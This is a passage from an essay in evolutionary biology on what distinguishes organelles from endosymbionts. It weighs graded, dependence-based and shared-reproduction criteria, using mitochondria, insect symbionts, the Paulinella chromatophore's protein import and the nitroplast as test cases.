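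To show that the distinction is empty, a defender of the graded view would need a further premise. One possibility is that the cases are spread evenly, with no clusters, but the evidence for this is poor. Ball and colleagues stress that endosymbionts are very common in nature, which means that what happened to mitochondria and plastids has had many chances to happen again. If the transition were smooth, one might expect many more organelles of that kind. But the apparent gap may partly reflect age, because the two undisputed organelles have had more than a billion years to accumulate imported proteins. It may also partly reflect where biologists have looked. They have already found some intermediate cases among insects. Oborník counts 22 proteins that support the mealybug endosymbiont *Tremblaya* and are encoded in the host's nucleus by genes that came from other bacteria. A report in The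 Scientist described evidence that bacterial genes in the mealybug's genome work with its other endosymbiont, *Moranella*, in a pathway about as interconnected as those that link mitochondria to the nucleus.

A better premise is that the three measures rank the cases differently. Biologists who disagree about when a tadpole becomes a frog can still agree on which of two tadpoles is further along, but they cannot agree on whether the diatom in a dinotom is more integrated than the algae in a coral. More data would not help, because they disagree about what to count. Even so, mitochondria score higher than coral algae on all three measures, so no choice of weights could reverse their order. The premise therefore leaves the order of cases in the middle of the range unsettled, while those at the ends remain clear.

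The strongest premise against a fixed line would be that no step in integration matters more than the others. If each lost gene or imported protein added only a little more of the same difference, any line would be arbitrary. The best reply is that one step does matter more. Once an endosymbiont has crossed Nowack's line, no supply of nutrients can enable it to live outside its host, and natural selection can no longer favour a variant that leaves. This is a difference in both mechanism and evolutionary prospects, which is what McCutcheon and Keeling asked for.

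The reply shows that one step has special consequences. It makes a weaker case that this step should decide how biologists use the word "organelle", since losing the ability to divide without the host also limits what an endosymbiont can become. The boundary remains somewhat vague, because a damaged gene may slow an endosymbiont down before the gene's loss becomes fatal, and for a while some members of a population will have a working copy and others will not. But a boundary that is briefly blurred is much more informative than no boundary.

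Protein import can also serve as a working test without marking a deep division in nature. *Endosymbiosis* treats it as an "operational distinction", by which an organelle relies on host proteins for at least some functions other than nutrition. Keeling and Archibald could accept this as a guide to what researchers should look for and still hold that the process has no natural dividing line.

### What a graded account can predict

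Measuring integration by degrees can yield predictions as well as descriptions, because the measures constrain one another. An endosymbiont that cannot import proteins should be unable to lose the genes for functions that must be carried out inside it, however long the partnership lasts and however well the two partners coordinate their division. The dinotoms fit this prediction. Oborník thinks the lack of import may explain why their diatom endosymbiont has stayed nearly complete, keeping a nucleus and mitochondria that other algae acquired in this way have usually lost. A drastically reduced endosymbiont that received no proteins from its host or from another endosymbiont would be evidence against this account.

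Biologists can also partly predict which genes disappear. A statistical model trained on the genes that mitochondria have kept can predict which ones plastids have kept, and the reverse also works. For example, genes are more likely to stay if their proteins strongly repel water. Endosymbionts in insects, algae and protists differ from their free-living relatives in some of the same chemical properties. This suggests that similar pressures act on endosymbionts and organelles, wherever biologists draw the line between them, although it does not rule out an additional change at that line.

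The graded view is most useful for explaining differences among undisputed organelles. Most of the many algae and parasites that have stopped photosynthesising still keep their plastids. Oborník's explanation is that the host and the endosymbiont originally had duplicate pathways for making substances such as haem and fatty acids. The host lost its own copies, so the plastid remained essential after its original benefit had gone. This complicates Nowack's requirement that an organelle benefit its host. A cell that gets its fatty acids from a plastid may be no better off than an ancestor that made them itself, but it would die without the plastid.

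If hosts keep their organelles because of this kind of dependence, a host should be able to lose one only after finding another source of what it supplies. The known losses fit this prediction. The parasites *Cryptosporidium* and *Hematodinium* have no plastid, and they can take the substances it once made from the organisms they infect. Oxymonads could lose their mitochondria because they had acquired bacterial genes for assembling iron-sulphur clusters, small structures that many enzymes need and that mitochondria normally help to make.

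## The view that shared reproduction and descent make an organelle

Gruber distinguishes organelles from endosymbionts by what happens to the two partners over many generations. If they can only breed, spread and split into new species together, Gruber counts them as one species and the former endosymbiont as one of its organelles. Tests based on genes, nutrients or coordinated division concern how the partners work together.

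### Gruber's criterion

Gruber calls this coupling sexual symbiont integration. It partly concerns genetic recombination, the mixing of DNA from different individuals, which eukaryotes do through sex and bacteria do in other ways. Partners ordinarily recombine independently, each with its own kind, but once they are fully integrated, the endosymbiont's genes can meet those of another individual only when the hosts mate. The partners must also have matching effective population sizes, a measure of how strongly chance affects their genes, and neither can form a new species without the other.

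Genetic, cellular and metabolic integration can contribute to this coupling, but none guarantees it. A gene that moves to the nucleus immediately comes under the host's system of inheritance, but the endosymbiont it left may still be able to live alone. An endosymbiont that passes from parent to offspring may also spread to unrelated hosts, or exchange genes with another strain inside the same host. Two partners may need each other's nutrients to survive while each keeps its own way of recombining genes.

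This criterion concerns an outcome, so the mechanism doesn't matter. An endosymbiont could in principle qualify without importing any proteins, and importing many wouldn't guarantee that it qualified. The host doesn't have to benefit either, although Nowack's definition requires that it does. Leaving benefit out is an advantage, because benefit is hard to judge even for mitochondria. Zachar and Boza (2020), in *Endosymbiosis before eukaryotes*, note that one could describe modern eukaryotes as simply exploiting their mitochondria for ATP.

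### Coral algae and mitochondria

Many corals cannot complete their life cycle without their algae, but the algae can often live without corals. One coral may contain several species or strains of algae, and one kind of alga may live in several species of host. The algae can therefore become more or less common without any matching change in the number of corals. Each partner also recombines its genes in its own way. If some of the algae began to colonise a different range of hosts, they could become a separate species while the corals remained one. For these reasons, Gruber rates their sexual integration as low, even though they exchange large amounts of nutrients.

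Human mitochondria come from the mother's egg, and they die with the body unless they are in an egg that becomes a child. Gut bacteria, by contrast, can pass from one person to another and outlive the person they came from. Mitochondria no longer exchange genes the way free-living bacteria do. Most of the genes for their proteins are in the nucleus, where sex shuffles them along with the other nuclear genes.

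Mitochondria can even help cause speciation. The proteins encoded in the mitochondrial genome have to fit together with others encoded in the nucleus. If two populations have evolved separately, their hybrids may inherit mismatched proteins and do badly, which keeps the populations separate. But as Gruber points out, it is still the whole organism, mitochondria included, that splits into two species.

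### Whether the population sizes match

Gruber claims that mitochondria have the same effective population size as the species they belong to. Population geneticists use this measure to compare populations that differ in how many of their members breed and how evenly. *Effective Population Size* defines it as the size of an idealised population with the same rate of genetic drift, which is random change in how common gene variants are. Drift is faster in small populations.

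Taken literally, this is wrong for most animals. In a population of 1,000 breeding adults, half of them female, the adults carry 2,000 copies of a typical nuclear gene, two each. Fathers normally pass on no mitochondrial DNA, and biologists usually treat each mother as having a single type, so the adults transmit only about 500 copies of it. Genetic drift therefore affects mitochondrial DNA about four times as strongly, and this ratio is the same at any population size.

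Even the factor of four depends on how the hosts mate. With *M* breeding males and *F* breeding females, the usual formula for the effective size of the nuclear population is 4*MF*/(*M* + *F*). Doubling this gives the effective number of nuclear copies, while the number of mitochondrial copies is *F*. The table gives both numbers for 800 breeding adults.

| Breeding males | Breeding females | Effective nuclear copies | Effective mitochondrial copies |
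|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | 1,600 | 400 |
| 100 | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| 20 | 780 | 156 | 780 |

Mitochondrial and nuclear DNA have equal effective population sizes only when there are seven breeding females for every breeding male. In species such as the elephant seal, a few males can father most of the young, so mitochondrial DNA could have the larger size.

Gruber's claim holds if it means that the two population sizes are coupled, not equal. Once we know how many males and females breed, and how evenly, we can work out both sizes. Mitochondria cannot become more numerous in the next generation of hosts unless more females breed. Fathers pass the Y chromosome only to sons, so a population with equal numbers of each sex also has about *N*/2 copies of it, but nobody concludes that it is a separate species living in men. No similar rule connects the number of coral algae to the number of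 corals.

The coupling is difficult to check from DNA alone. The Scientist reported on a study that used nuclear DNA from 417 species and mitochondrial DNA from 1,683 to test whether larger populations had greater genetic diversity. Mitochondrial diversity was a poor guide to population size, perhaps because natural selection acts on it more than biologists had assumed. The simple calculation also ignores exceptions. *Revealing the hidden complexities of mtDNA inheritance (2008)* describes mitochondrial inheritance in animals as mostly but not strictly maternal, and a few individuals have more than one type of mitochondrial DNA. These complications change the numbers but do not give mitochondria an independent population.

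### From two reproducers to one

Gruber's criterion treats a eukaryotic cell and its mitochondria as one thing that reproduces. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has tried to explain how two things could become one in this way. His subject is the evolutionary individual, a unit that varies, reproduces and passes on its traits, so that natural selection can act on it as a whole. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Individuals*, distinguishes three kinds of reproduction:

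- A simple reproducer, such as a bacterium, has its own machinery for reproducing.
- A collective reproducer, such as an animal, consists of parts that can themselves reproduce.
- A scaffolded reproducer, such as a virus or a gene, relies on machinery outside itself.

Two organisms can live together without forming a collective reproducer. Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, gives the example of gobies, small fish that share burrows with shrimp. Each species produces only its own offspring, so it would be a stretch to say that the pair reproduces. Lichens, which are partnerships between fungi and algae or cyanobacteria, come closer. Some release small packages that contain both partners and grow into new lichens. But the fungus can also release its own spores, which have to find suitable algae. Such a lichen sometimes reproduces as a unit, but its partners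 are not fully coupled in Gruber's sense.

These categories let us describe the origin of the eukaryotic cell as a series of changes in reproduction. It began with two simple reproducers, a bacterium and its future host. After the bacterium moved in, both could at first have kept reproducing separately, as the goby and shrimp do. The pair became a collective reproducer once dividing hosts reliably passed bacteria to their daughter cells. Pairs that worked well together could then leave more pairs like themselves. *Host-initiated microbial association leads to stable ectosymbiosis in an ecological model* argues that selection can also favour pairs of microbes that live attached to each other, with neither inside the other, if partners end up together in the next generation more often than they would by chance.

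The bacterium then lost genes and came to depend on the host's machinery, so its reproduction shifted from simple towards scaffolded. As the cell's parts lost the ability to reproduce alone, the cell became more like a simple reproducer again. Godfrey-Smith, quoted in *Scaffolded Reproducers, Scaffolded Agents*, calls the eukaryotic cell "a former collective" that still has some features of one.

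Godfrey-Smith describes parts that have gone through this process as partly "de-Darwinized". They still vary and reproduce, but they can no longer evolve very far on their own. A skin cell that divides faster than its neighbours gains no long-term advantage, because skin cells do not give rise to offspring. Mitochondria have kept somewhat more independence. They multiply and die throughout the life of a cell, and when it divides they end up in the daughter cells more or less at random. A variant that copies its DNA unusually fast can spread within a cell even if it is worse at supplying energy. If this happens in the cells that produce eggs, the variant can reach the next generation. Gruber's coupling therefore holds between hosts, but mitochondria still compete to some extent within each host.

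Biologists disagree about whether shared reproduction should matter this much. *The relativity of Darwinian populations and the ecology of endosymbiosis* argues against Dupré and O'Malley's proposal that the most fundamental unit of selection is a network of hosts and microbes that interact biochemically. It holds that a host and a microbe that exchange essential chemicals but do not reproduce as a whole are not such a unit. This seems right as a claim about natural selection, since a useful combination that breaks up in every generation has no offspring to inherit it. But the combination can still matter to how either organism works. In *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, Wilmsen and Kost (2026) separate function from selection by classifying living things on both a physiological and an evolutionary component.

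### Endosymbionts that get replaced

Insect endosymbionts are the hardest test of Gruber's view. The facultative ones, which the host can live without, move between hosts and show signs of recombination, so they do not qualify as organelles. The obligate ones, which the host needs, do neither, and they form new species along with their insects. *Heritable symbiosis* (Bennett and Moran, 2015) reports, for example, that *Buchnera aphidicola* colonised an ancestor of aphids about 150 million years ago and persists in almost all of the 5,000 living species. There is a good case for calling such a bacterium an organelle if only its history counts.

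But insects have sometimes lost an obligate endosymbiont and acquired another. Gruber therefore hesitates to call these bacteria organelles and suggests considering the risk of future replacement. This requirement is awkward because two endosymbionts with identical genomes and histories could be classified differently if only one had a suitable competitor nearby. The same difficulty applies to plastids, since some algae have replaced theirs.

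Replacement ends a partnership, but it doesn't show that the partners were never integrated. If a line of insects swaps one bacterium for another after 100 million years, the first bacterium's lineage still could not have continued without the host during that time, though the replacement shows that the host's lineage could continue without that bacterium. The endosymbiont can therefore be much more tightly coupled to the host than the host is to it. If Gruber requires the coupling to be equally tight on both sides, even mitochondria may not qualify as organelles, since the oxymonads lost theirs.

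### Organelles that cross between species

Mitochondria can also move from one species to another. When two species interbreed and the hybrids breed repeatedly with one of them, mitochondria from the other can spread through that species' population. An animal may then have most of its nuclear genes from one species and its mitochondria from another. Gruber replies that the mitochondria still arrived through the hosts' mating, at first along with a complete set of nuclear genes. Nuclear genes can cross between species in the same way, and nobody regards them as separate organisms for that reason.

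The reply does not work for grafted plants. Plastid genomes can cross the join between two grafted species without mating, and Gruber accepts that this is a more drastic challenge. Even if such transfers are rare and the plastid is immediately tied to its new host, the same could be true of an insect bacterium that occasionally changes hosts. To treat the two differently, Gruber has to decide how often an endosymbiont may escape before it counts as independent, which brings back some of the vagueness the criterion was supposed to remove.

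### The problem of proving an absence

Gruber's criterion is hard to test because a biologist has to show that endosymbionts do not recombine. They might recombine only once in thousands of generations, or only in hosts that nobody has sampled. Protein import can be demonstrated by finding a host-made protein inside an endosymbiont. Gruber concedes that import, genome size and genome loss are all easier to test, and admits to relying on a lack of evidence for recombination in *Paulinella*.

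If neither partner recombines, there is no mating to couple, so the criterion can be applied only by checking whether the partners descend together and whether their numbers rise and fall together. Shared descent in an old partnership may show in the partners' family trees, which should branch in the same order, but a young partnership may not have split into enough species for the comparison to be informative.

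### Why domesticated species are not organelles

Oborník compared organelles with domesticated organisms, so Gruber considers whether domesticated species are integrated with *Homo sapiens*. Humans decide which dogs, chickens and wheat plants breed, and how many there are, so these species have lost their independence in recombination and population size. Gruber calls this loss the prime criterion for sexual integration, but concludes that domesticated species are not integrated with humans.

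One reason is that people and domesticated species can usually live without each other. Human populations have thrived without wheat, rice or potatoes, and feral populations show that many domesticated species can live without people. But if wheat doesn't count as an organelle because humans can do without that particular crop, then an insect's bacterium shouldn't count if the insect can replace it, and neither should a plastid if an alga can replace it. The evidence from feral populations is more convincing, because a feral pig can find its own food and mates, whereas no plastid can live in the wild.

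Gruber's other reason is that domesticated species can give rise to new species while their breeders do not. Bread wheat arose under cultivation when different species hybridised and their descendants kept full sets of chromosomes from each, but the farmers who grew it remained one species. Breeders' life cycles also need not match those of the species they control, which can be as different as yeast and dogs. A farmer can decide which cows have calves without tying the farmer's own reproduction to theirs. Control over another's reproduction is therefore different from shared reproduction, and this distinction also matters to whether humans and AI could form a new evolutionary individual.

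### Which partner is the host

If an endosymbiont and its host have become one species, biologists must decide which partner's name it keeps. Oborník playfully suggested taking the bacterium's side and viewing humans as sophisticated mobile incubators for their mitochondria. Dependence doesn't identify the host, because human cells and their mitochondria need each other. Gruber instead defines the host as the partner that has kept its life cycle and its way of recombining. Mitochondria reach the next generation through eukaryotic cell division, egg production and fertilisation, while eukaryotes do not reproduce by any bacterial cycle. By this rule, the eukaryote is the host and human mitochondria belong to the human species.

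The rule does not depend on size or on which partner is inside the other. If an endosymbiont somehow imposed its own life cycle on the cell around it, Gruber would have to call the endosymbiont the host.

The rule is harder to apply to the first mitochondria. Zachar and Boza note that the original host was presumably an archaeon and that nobody knows in what order it acquired eukaryotic features. If eukaryotic sex evolved only after the bacterium entered the host, neither partner had a eukaryotic sexual cycle to keep. Gruber could still point to the host's cell division cycle, if it persisted through the merger. Another possible basis is an asymmetry described by the biologist Hainfried Schenk, in which the host gains genetic information while the endosymbiont is reduced.

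## The Paulinella chromatophore as a test case

*Paulinella chromatophora* is a freshwater amoeba that lives in an oval shell of silica scales. Each cell contains two blue-green, sausage-shaped bodies called chromatophores that photosynthesize. Robert Lauterborn described the species in 1895 from an old bed of the upper Rhine, but nobody established a lasting culture until 1990. Related amoebae eat bacteria, but biologists have never seen *P. chromatophora* digest anything. *Evidence of a putative CO2 delivery system to the chromatophore* describes its way of life as fully photosynthetic.

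Under a microscope, a chromatophore looks like an oversized cyanobacterium. It has a thick peptidoglycan wall and divides by splitting in two. Sørensen and colleagues put its volume at about 140 times that of its free-living relatives. In 2005 Marin and colleagues compared its ribosomal DNA with that of cyanobacteria and plastids. The chromatophore belonged with *Synechococcus* and *Prochlorococcus*, two groups of free-living cyanobacteria, and was not especially close to plastids. *Paulinella* therefore acquired photosynthesis independently of plants and their algal relatives.

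Sørensen and colleagues date the chromatophore's origin to roughly 90 to 140 million years ago. *Paulinella acadia sp. nov., a New Photosynthetic Species* gives a wider range of 60 to 200 million years. No fossil records the event. The 60-million-year figure comes from estimates of how long disabled genes take to disappear from an endosymbiont's genome, and the 200-million-year figure from when *Paulinella* diverged from a non-photosynthetic relative. Since the plastids of plants are probably at least 1.5 billion years old, the chromatophore has had less than a seventh as long to become part of its host.

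### The 2006 exchange

The ribosomal DNA revived an old question about whether the chromatophore was an organelle or a cyanobacterium living in an amoeba. In a letter to *Current Biology* in December 2006, Theissen and Martin treated protein import as the difference between organelles and endosymbionts, and nobody had found a host protein inside a chromatophore. Debashish Bhattacharya and John Archibald defended its standing as an organelle in a reply published the same month.

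Neither side had the evidence to prove its case. Biologists had analysed only three short stretches of chromatophore DNA, the longest of them less than 10,000 letters. Theissen and Martin could point out that no imported protein was known, but this was weak evidence because nobody had searched thoroughly for one. Bhattacharya and Archibald could not say how many genes the chromatophore had lost, and had no example of a gene that had moved to the nucleus or of a protein that had returned to the chromatophore.

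Bhattacharya later co-wrote *A single origin of the photosynthetic organelle in different Paulinella lineages* (2009), which gives two main reasons for calling the chromatophore an organelle. The amoeba appears to regulate the chromatophore's division, and the chromatophore has lost two thirds of its coding capacity. Only the first reason was available in 2006, and neither would satisfy someone who required protein import.

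### What the genome left open

The complete chromatophore genome, published in 2008, has about 1 million base pairs, the paired letters of DNA. Different strains have roughly 860 to 880 protein-coding genes. A free-living relative, *Synechococcus* WH5701, has about 3 million base pairs and 3,346 genes. The chromatophore has lost the whole tricarboxylic acid cycle, a set of reactions that provides cells with energy and chemical building blocks. It also cannot make five amino acids and several of the small molecules that enzymes need.

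These losses explain why the chromatophore cannot grow on its own, but they don't show that it needs host proteins, since the amoeba could supply the missing substances as small molecules. The chromatophore had also kept nearly all its genes for photosynthesis. *Evolving a photosynthetic organelle*, which Archibald wrote with Takuro Nakayama in 2012, points out that the chromatophore's gene loss was about as severe as that of the aphid endosymbiont *Buchnera*, which biologists did not consider an organelle. The genome therefore could not settle whether the chromatophore was an organelle.

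When Keeling and Archibald wrote, biologists knew which genes the chromatophore had lost but not whether anything the host made had replaced them. Biologists would have had trouble classifying it even with a precise definition, so the boundary between endosymbionts and organelles looked blurred to Keeling and Archibald partly because evidence was missing.

Researchers next found evidence of endosymbiotic gene transfer. By 2012, they had identified 33 genes of chromatophore origin in the nuclei of two *Paulinella* strains. Contamination with chromatophore DNA was unlikely, because the genes had taken on the chemical composition of nuclear genes and some contained introns, the non-coding interruptions typical of nuclear genes. Most encoded photosynthesis proteins, which would be of little use outside the chromatophore. Yet these proteins did not seem to have transit peptides. When Bhattacharya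 and Jeferson Gross cited *Paulinella* in 2011 as a second run of organelle evolution, a referee objected that nobody had yet documented protein import there. They agreed and added a note saying so.

### Tracing two proteins

Eva Nowack and Arthur Grossman supplied the missing evidence in 2012 by studying photosystem I, a cluster of proteins that captures energy from light. Chromatophore genes encode most of its parts, but the genes for two small ones, PsaE and PsaK, had moved to the nucleus. If these two proteins were in working photosystems, either the host's messenger RNA entered the chromatophore and was translated there, or the host made the proteins and sent them in.

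The chromatophore has bacterial-type ribosomes and the cytosol has eukaryotic ones, and some drugs block one type while leaving the other working. Nowack and Grossman gave the cells radioactive material that becomes part of any newly made protein, together with a drug against one type of ribosome or the other. They then isolated photosystem I to see which of its parts were new. Eukaryotic ribosomes had made PsaE and PsaK, which joined the parts made inside the chromatophore.

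To see where PsaE went, the researchers used immunogold microscopy, in which antibodies that bind a chosen protein carry gold particles visible under an electron microscope. Gold accumulated on the chromatophore's photosynthetic membranes. It also appeared on the Golgi apparatus, a stack of membranes where the cell sorts proteins, many of them for export. This suggested that PsaE passes through the Golgi on its way to the chromatophore. The researchers examined only PsaE this way, so PsaK could have taken another route.

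Archibald and Nakayama thought the work "effectively puts to rest doubts" about whether the chromatophore was an organelle. The chromatophore met Cavalier-Smith and Lee's criterion, since genes had moved to the nucleus and their products had returned. It was less clear whether it met Nowack's, because the experiments had followed PsaE and two versions of PsaK, and finding these small imported proteins in a photosystem does not show that the chromatophore would die without them.

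### Hundreds of imported proteins

In *Massive protein import into the early-evolutionary-stage photosynthetic organelle*, Singer, Poschmann and colleagues (2017) searched much more broadly, using mass spectrometry, which identifies proteins by weighing their fragments and matching the weights to those expected from known gene sequences. They identified around 200 proteins encoded in the nucleus in material from chromatophores. Many of the longer ones began with a similar stretch of amino acids. They searched the amoeba's other nuclear sequences for this stretch and found further candidates, bringing the total into the hundreds.

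The shared stretch makes it unlikely that the long proteins as a group were in the sample only because they had stuck to the outside of chromatophores. Later mass spectrometry also showed that most of them had lost about their first 50 amino acids, as expected if an enzyme removed part of a targeting signal along the way.

Most of the imported proteins come from genes that the host already had. In *photosynthesis originates from undigested bacteria*, a statement from Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf, Nowack said that hardly any of the genes for these proteins came from the chromatophore's cyanobacterial ancestor, while some came from other bacteria that the amoeba's ancestors had eaten. Sørensen and colleagues now count about 60 nuclear genes from endosymbiotic gene transfer and 170 from horizontal gene transfer.

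These numbers count against the view that organelle formation is chiefly the movement of an endosymbiont's genes to the nucleus. The chromatophore has about 2,500 fewer genes than *Synechococcus* WH5701, which suggests that only about one lost gene in 40 ended up in the nucleus. The comparison is rough because WH5701 is a living relative of the chromatophore, not its ancestor.

Some of the imported proteins replace functions the chromatophore has lost. They include a DNA polymerase, which copies DNA, and the ligase that the chromatophore can no longer make. Others add functions that its ancestor may never have had.

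### How the proteins get in

The imported proteins fall into two groups by length. The short ones have fewer than 90 amino acids and no obvious targeting signal. The long ones generally have more than 250, including a targeting signal of about 200, several times the length of many plastid transit peptides.

An electron microscope shows two membranes around the chromatophore, with the wall between them. The inner membrane is bacterial, but the outer one probably came from the host. The chromatophore has lost the genes for lipopolysaccharides and for the core of the BAM complex, which are normal parts of a bacterial outer membrane, and these genes don't seem to have moved to the nucleus. If the host did supply the outer membrane, its cells already had a way to get proteins across, because eukaryotic cells move proteins between compartments in vesicles (small membrane sacs), and *Paulinella*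 would not have needed anything like the TOC complex.

Klimenko, Reiners and colleagues (2025), in *The Paulinella chromatophore transit peptide part2 adopts a structural fold*, describe the likely route of a long protein:

1. As a ribosome makes the protein, a water-repelling helix in the first part of the signal anchors it in the membrane of the endoplasmic reticulum, the network where cells make many of the proteins they export. The front tip stays in the cytosol and the rest of the protein passes inside.
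2. The tip has a binding site for an adaptor, a group of proteins that loads cargo into vesicles. This probably happens at the Golgi.
3. The vesicle fuses with the chromatophore's outer membrane and releases the protein into the space beneath it. An enzyme cuts off the first part of the signal, possibly at this stage.
4. The protein crosses the wall and the inner membrane with the second part of the signal still attached. Nobody knows how.

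The comparison with plastids matters most at the last step. Plastid transit peptides have no fixed shape, and the proteins attached to them unfold to pass through the import channels. Klimenko and colleagues suspected that the second part of the *Paulinella* signal was different. The program AlphaFold 3 could not predict its shape with any confidence, so they made the signals of three proteins in the bacterium *Escherichia coli* and tried to crystallize them. Two formed crystals good enough for X-ray analysis. The two signals had nearly identical compact cores, each with a flexible arm that could lie against the core or swing away from it.

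The core resembles a family of enzymes, the γ-glutamyl cyclotransferases. Many of these cut small molecules that contain a particular chemical bond, which also occurs in the links of a bacterial wall. But the signal lacks the amino acid thought to do the cutting. Klimenko and colleagues considered whether it might instead bind to the wall and guide the protein to a gap, but they detected no binding to two wall fragments from *E. coli*. Nobody has analysed the chromatophore's own wall, so the signal may bind a fragment they didn't test, but for now we can't tell from the resemblance what the signal does.

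Sørensen and colleagues conclude that the long proteins probably enter the chromatophore already folded. The evidence is indirect. A signal that folds when *E. coli* makes it should also fold in the amoeba, and a protein that has travelled by vesicle has had plenty of time to fold. In one of the crystals, a bond between two sulphur atoms held the core together, and such bonds form readily inside the endoplasmic reticulum. Something at the inner membrane might still unfold the protein, which they treat as an open question.

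It is also unclear why short proteins don't need the signal. Short and long proteins overlap in function, and both groups include proteins that bind DNA, so Klimenko and colleagues think size is the reason. The width of an unknown gate in the inner membrane, or of the mesh in the wall, could set the limit. In *E. coli*, compact proteins of up to about 50 kilodaltons (a unit of molecular mass) can pass through the stretched wall. A protein of 250 amino acids weighs only about 27 kilodaltons, so the chromatophore's wall would have to be considerably tighter to hold it back. That is possible, because cyanobacteria have thicker and more densely linked walls, and some of the imports weigh over 100 kilodaltons. However, one group of algae has plastids with a substantial wall and imports large proteins unfolded, so the chromatophore's wall is an obstacle only if proteins reach it folded.

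The short proteins may get through the inner membrane by themselves. Two families of them have cysteine patterns like those in the peptides that legumes send to their rhizobia. In the laboratory, these proteins bind to lipids from bacterial membranes and kill *E. coli*, as do some short proteins that appear to have other jobs, such as binding DNA. The cell would have little reason to send a toxin into an organelle it depends on, and the concentrations in these tests were probably far higher than those in the amoeba. The researchers who did the tests proposed that the ability to disturb membranes relates to how the short proteins enter the organelle, not to what they do inside it. This fits Caspari and Lafontaine's idea that protein import grew out of antimicrobial peptides, but the support would be stronger if someone had observed a short protein crossing the inner membrane.

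The chromatophore's route therefore has little in common with TOC and TIC, but it is similar to some other routes in eukaryotic cells. Algae that acquired their plastids by taking in another alga send proteins through the same vesicle system, and plants send a minority of their plastid proteins that way. *P. micropora*, the second *Paulinella* species that researchers have examined, has signals with the same main features, so the route probably evolved before the two species separated.

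The host and the chromatophore must also exchange many small molecules, but the chromatophore has few genes for transporters. Mitochondria and plastids use transporters made by the host for this exchange. *The Puzzle of Metabolite Exchange* reports a search for host-made transporters in the chromatophore's membrane, which unexpectedly found none.

### Division and gene expression

When a *Paulinella* cell is about to divide, it builds a second shell next to its own. One daughter cell squeezes through the opening into the new shell and takes one of the two chromatophores with it. The chromatophore in each cell then grows longer, bends into a horseshoe and splits, which brings the number back to two. So the chromatophores can multiply only as fast as their hosts. A *Paulinella* population in a good culture medium takes five to seven days to double, while free-living *Synechococcus* can double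 more than once a day.

It is less clear how the host keeps the two in step. In plants, nuclear genes encode the plastid-division proteins that came from cyanobacteria, but the chromatophore still has most of its own genes for division. The host may control a few steps that the chromatophore can no longer carry out alone, such as copying its DNA. The observed pattern shows that the divisions are coordinated, whichever partner's proteins are responsible.

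The host can probably also influence which chromatophore genes are active. About a fifth of the long imported proteins seem to be involved in copying DNA, reading genes or making proteins. They include likely transcription factors, which switch genes on and off, and a family of about 20 proteins that resemble regulators of chloroplast genes in green algae. Some control of this kind would be useful because photosystem I contains parts from both genomes, and a surplus from one would be wasted. These roles are inferences from the proteins' sequences. To confirm them, someone would have to change the amount of one of these proteins and show that a chromatophore gene's activity changed with it.

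### Applying the three positions

The chromatophore is an organelle under Nowack's dependence criterion. Every daughter cell inherits it, the host lives on the sugars it makes, and imported proteins do jobs it no longer has the genes for. Biologists infer from the missing genes that the chromatophore could not survive without these proteins. The inference is strong, because a bacterium that cannot join pieces of DNA cannot finish copying its chromosome.

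If integration is measured by degrees, the chromatophore comes close to the plastids but doesn't match them. It scores highly on cellular integration because it is strictly inherited, and on metabolic integration because the host gets its carbon from the chromatophore, which can't make several amino acids. Its genetic integration is mixed, since hundreds of its proteins come from the host but it has more than three times as many genes as any known plastid. The aphid bacterium *Buchnera* has a genome of about 640,000 base pairs, smaller than the chromatophore's. Judged by gene loss alone, it would be more genetically integrated than the chromatophore, even though researchers have found no sign that it imports proteins on a large scale.

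The chromatophore is also still changing. A Japanese strain has 27 chromatophore genes that the German strain lacks, and lacks 39 that the German strain has. The gene for another part of photosystem I has moved to the nucleus in the Japanese strain but is still in the chromatophore in the German one. These differences fit easily into a graded account. For those who draw a line at dependence, the chromatophore crossed it before these changes, which affect its status no more than later gene losses affect a plastid's.

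Gruber's criterion of shared reproduction and descent gives the same answer with somewhat less certainty. Nobody has found chromatophores living freely or moving between hosts, and the fixed number in each cell ties their population to that of the amoebae. *A single origin of the photosynthetic organelle in different Paulinella lineages* provides the main evidence for shared descent. It grouped the German and Japanese hosts together by their nuclear genes, and their chromatophores together by chromatophore genes. If one lineage had acquired its chromatophore separately, from another kind of cyanobacterium, the chromatophores would not have grouped together.

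This is a weaker test of shared descent than it may seem. Two lineages can branch in only one way, so once each pair had grouped together, the host and chromatophore trees had to match. Three lineages can branch in three ways, and four can branch in fifteen. The same study included chromatophore sequences from four more Japanese samples, but no host sequences for them. Biologists have since described more photosynthetic species, including *Paulinella acadia*, from a brackish beach in Canada. If the host and chromatophore trees matched across all of them, coincidence would be a poor explanation, though chromatophores might still occasionally exchange genes.

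The positions agree partly because the traits they are based on tend to cause one another. Strict inheritance leads to gene loss, and once host proteins take over the lost functions, the bacterium can no longer leave, which makes its inheritance stricter still. After about 100 million years, the chromatophore scores high on nearly every measure. The agreement therefore counts for less than three independent confirmations would, and it gives little reason to prefer one position to another.

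Gruber and Nowack would probably have disagreed about the chromatophore's ancestor. At some point it may already have passed reliably to every daughter cell and stopped living elsewhere, while still making all the proteins it needed. Gruber could have called it an organelle at that stage, but Nowack could not have. No living *Paulinella* is known to preserve that stage. The chromatophore also cannot show whether gene transfer matters in its own right, because it has transferred genes to the nucleus and also imports proteins. To test that, biologists need an endosymbiont that imports proteins from its host but has transferred no genes to the nucleus.

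## Whether an organelle needs gene transfer: the nitroplast

The marine alga *Braarudosphaera bigelowii* seems to contain such an endosymbiont, a cyanobacterium called UCYN-A. It fixes nitrogen, turning nitrogen gas into ammonia that cells can use. UCYN-A imports hundreds of proteins from the alga, yet nobody has found any of its genes in the alga's nucleus. Coale, Loconte and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Nitrogen-fixing organelle in a marine alga* that it had become an organelle, and called it the nitroplast.

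### UCYN-A and its host

According to the Advanced Light Source, an X-ray facility at Berkeley Lab, the marine scientist Jonathan Zehr found a short piece of DNA in Pacific seawater in 1998 that seemed to come from an unknown nitrogen-fixing cyanobacterium. *Discovery of an Endosymbiotic Nitrogen-Fixing Cyanobacterium UCYN-A in Braarudosphaera bigelowii (Prymnesiophyceae)* (Hagino, Onuma and colleagues, 2013) later reported this cyanobacterium, UCYN-A, inside *B. bigelowii*, a single-celled coastal alga with a fossil record of about 100 million years. Sørensen and colleagues estimate that the partnership is about 91 million years old, roughly the age of the *Paulinella* chromatophore. An alga normally contains one UCYN-A, which has two membranes and a wall of its own and is surrounded by at least one more membrane from the host.

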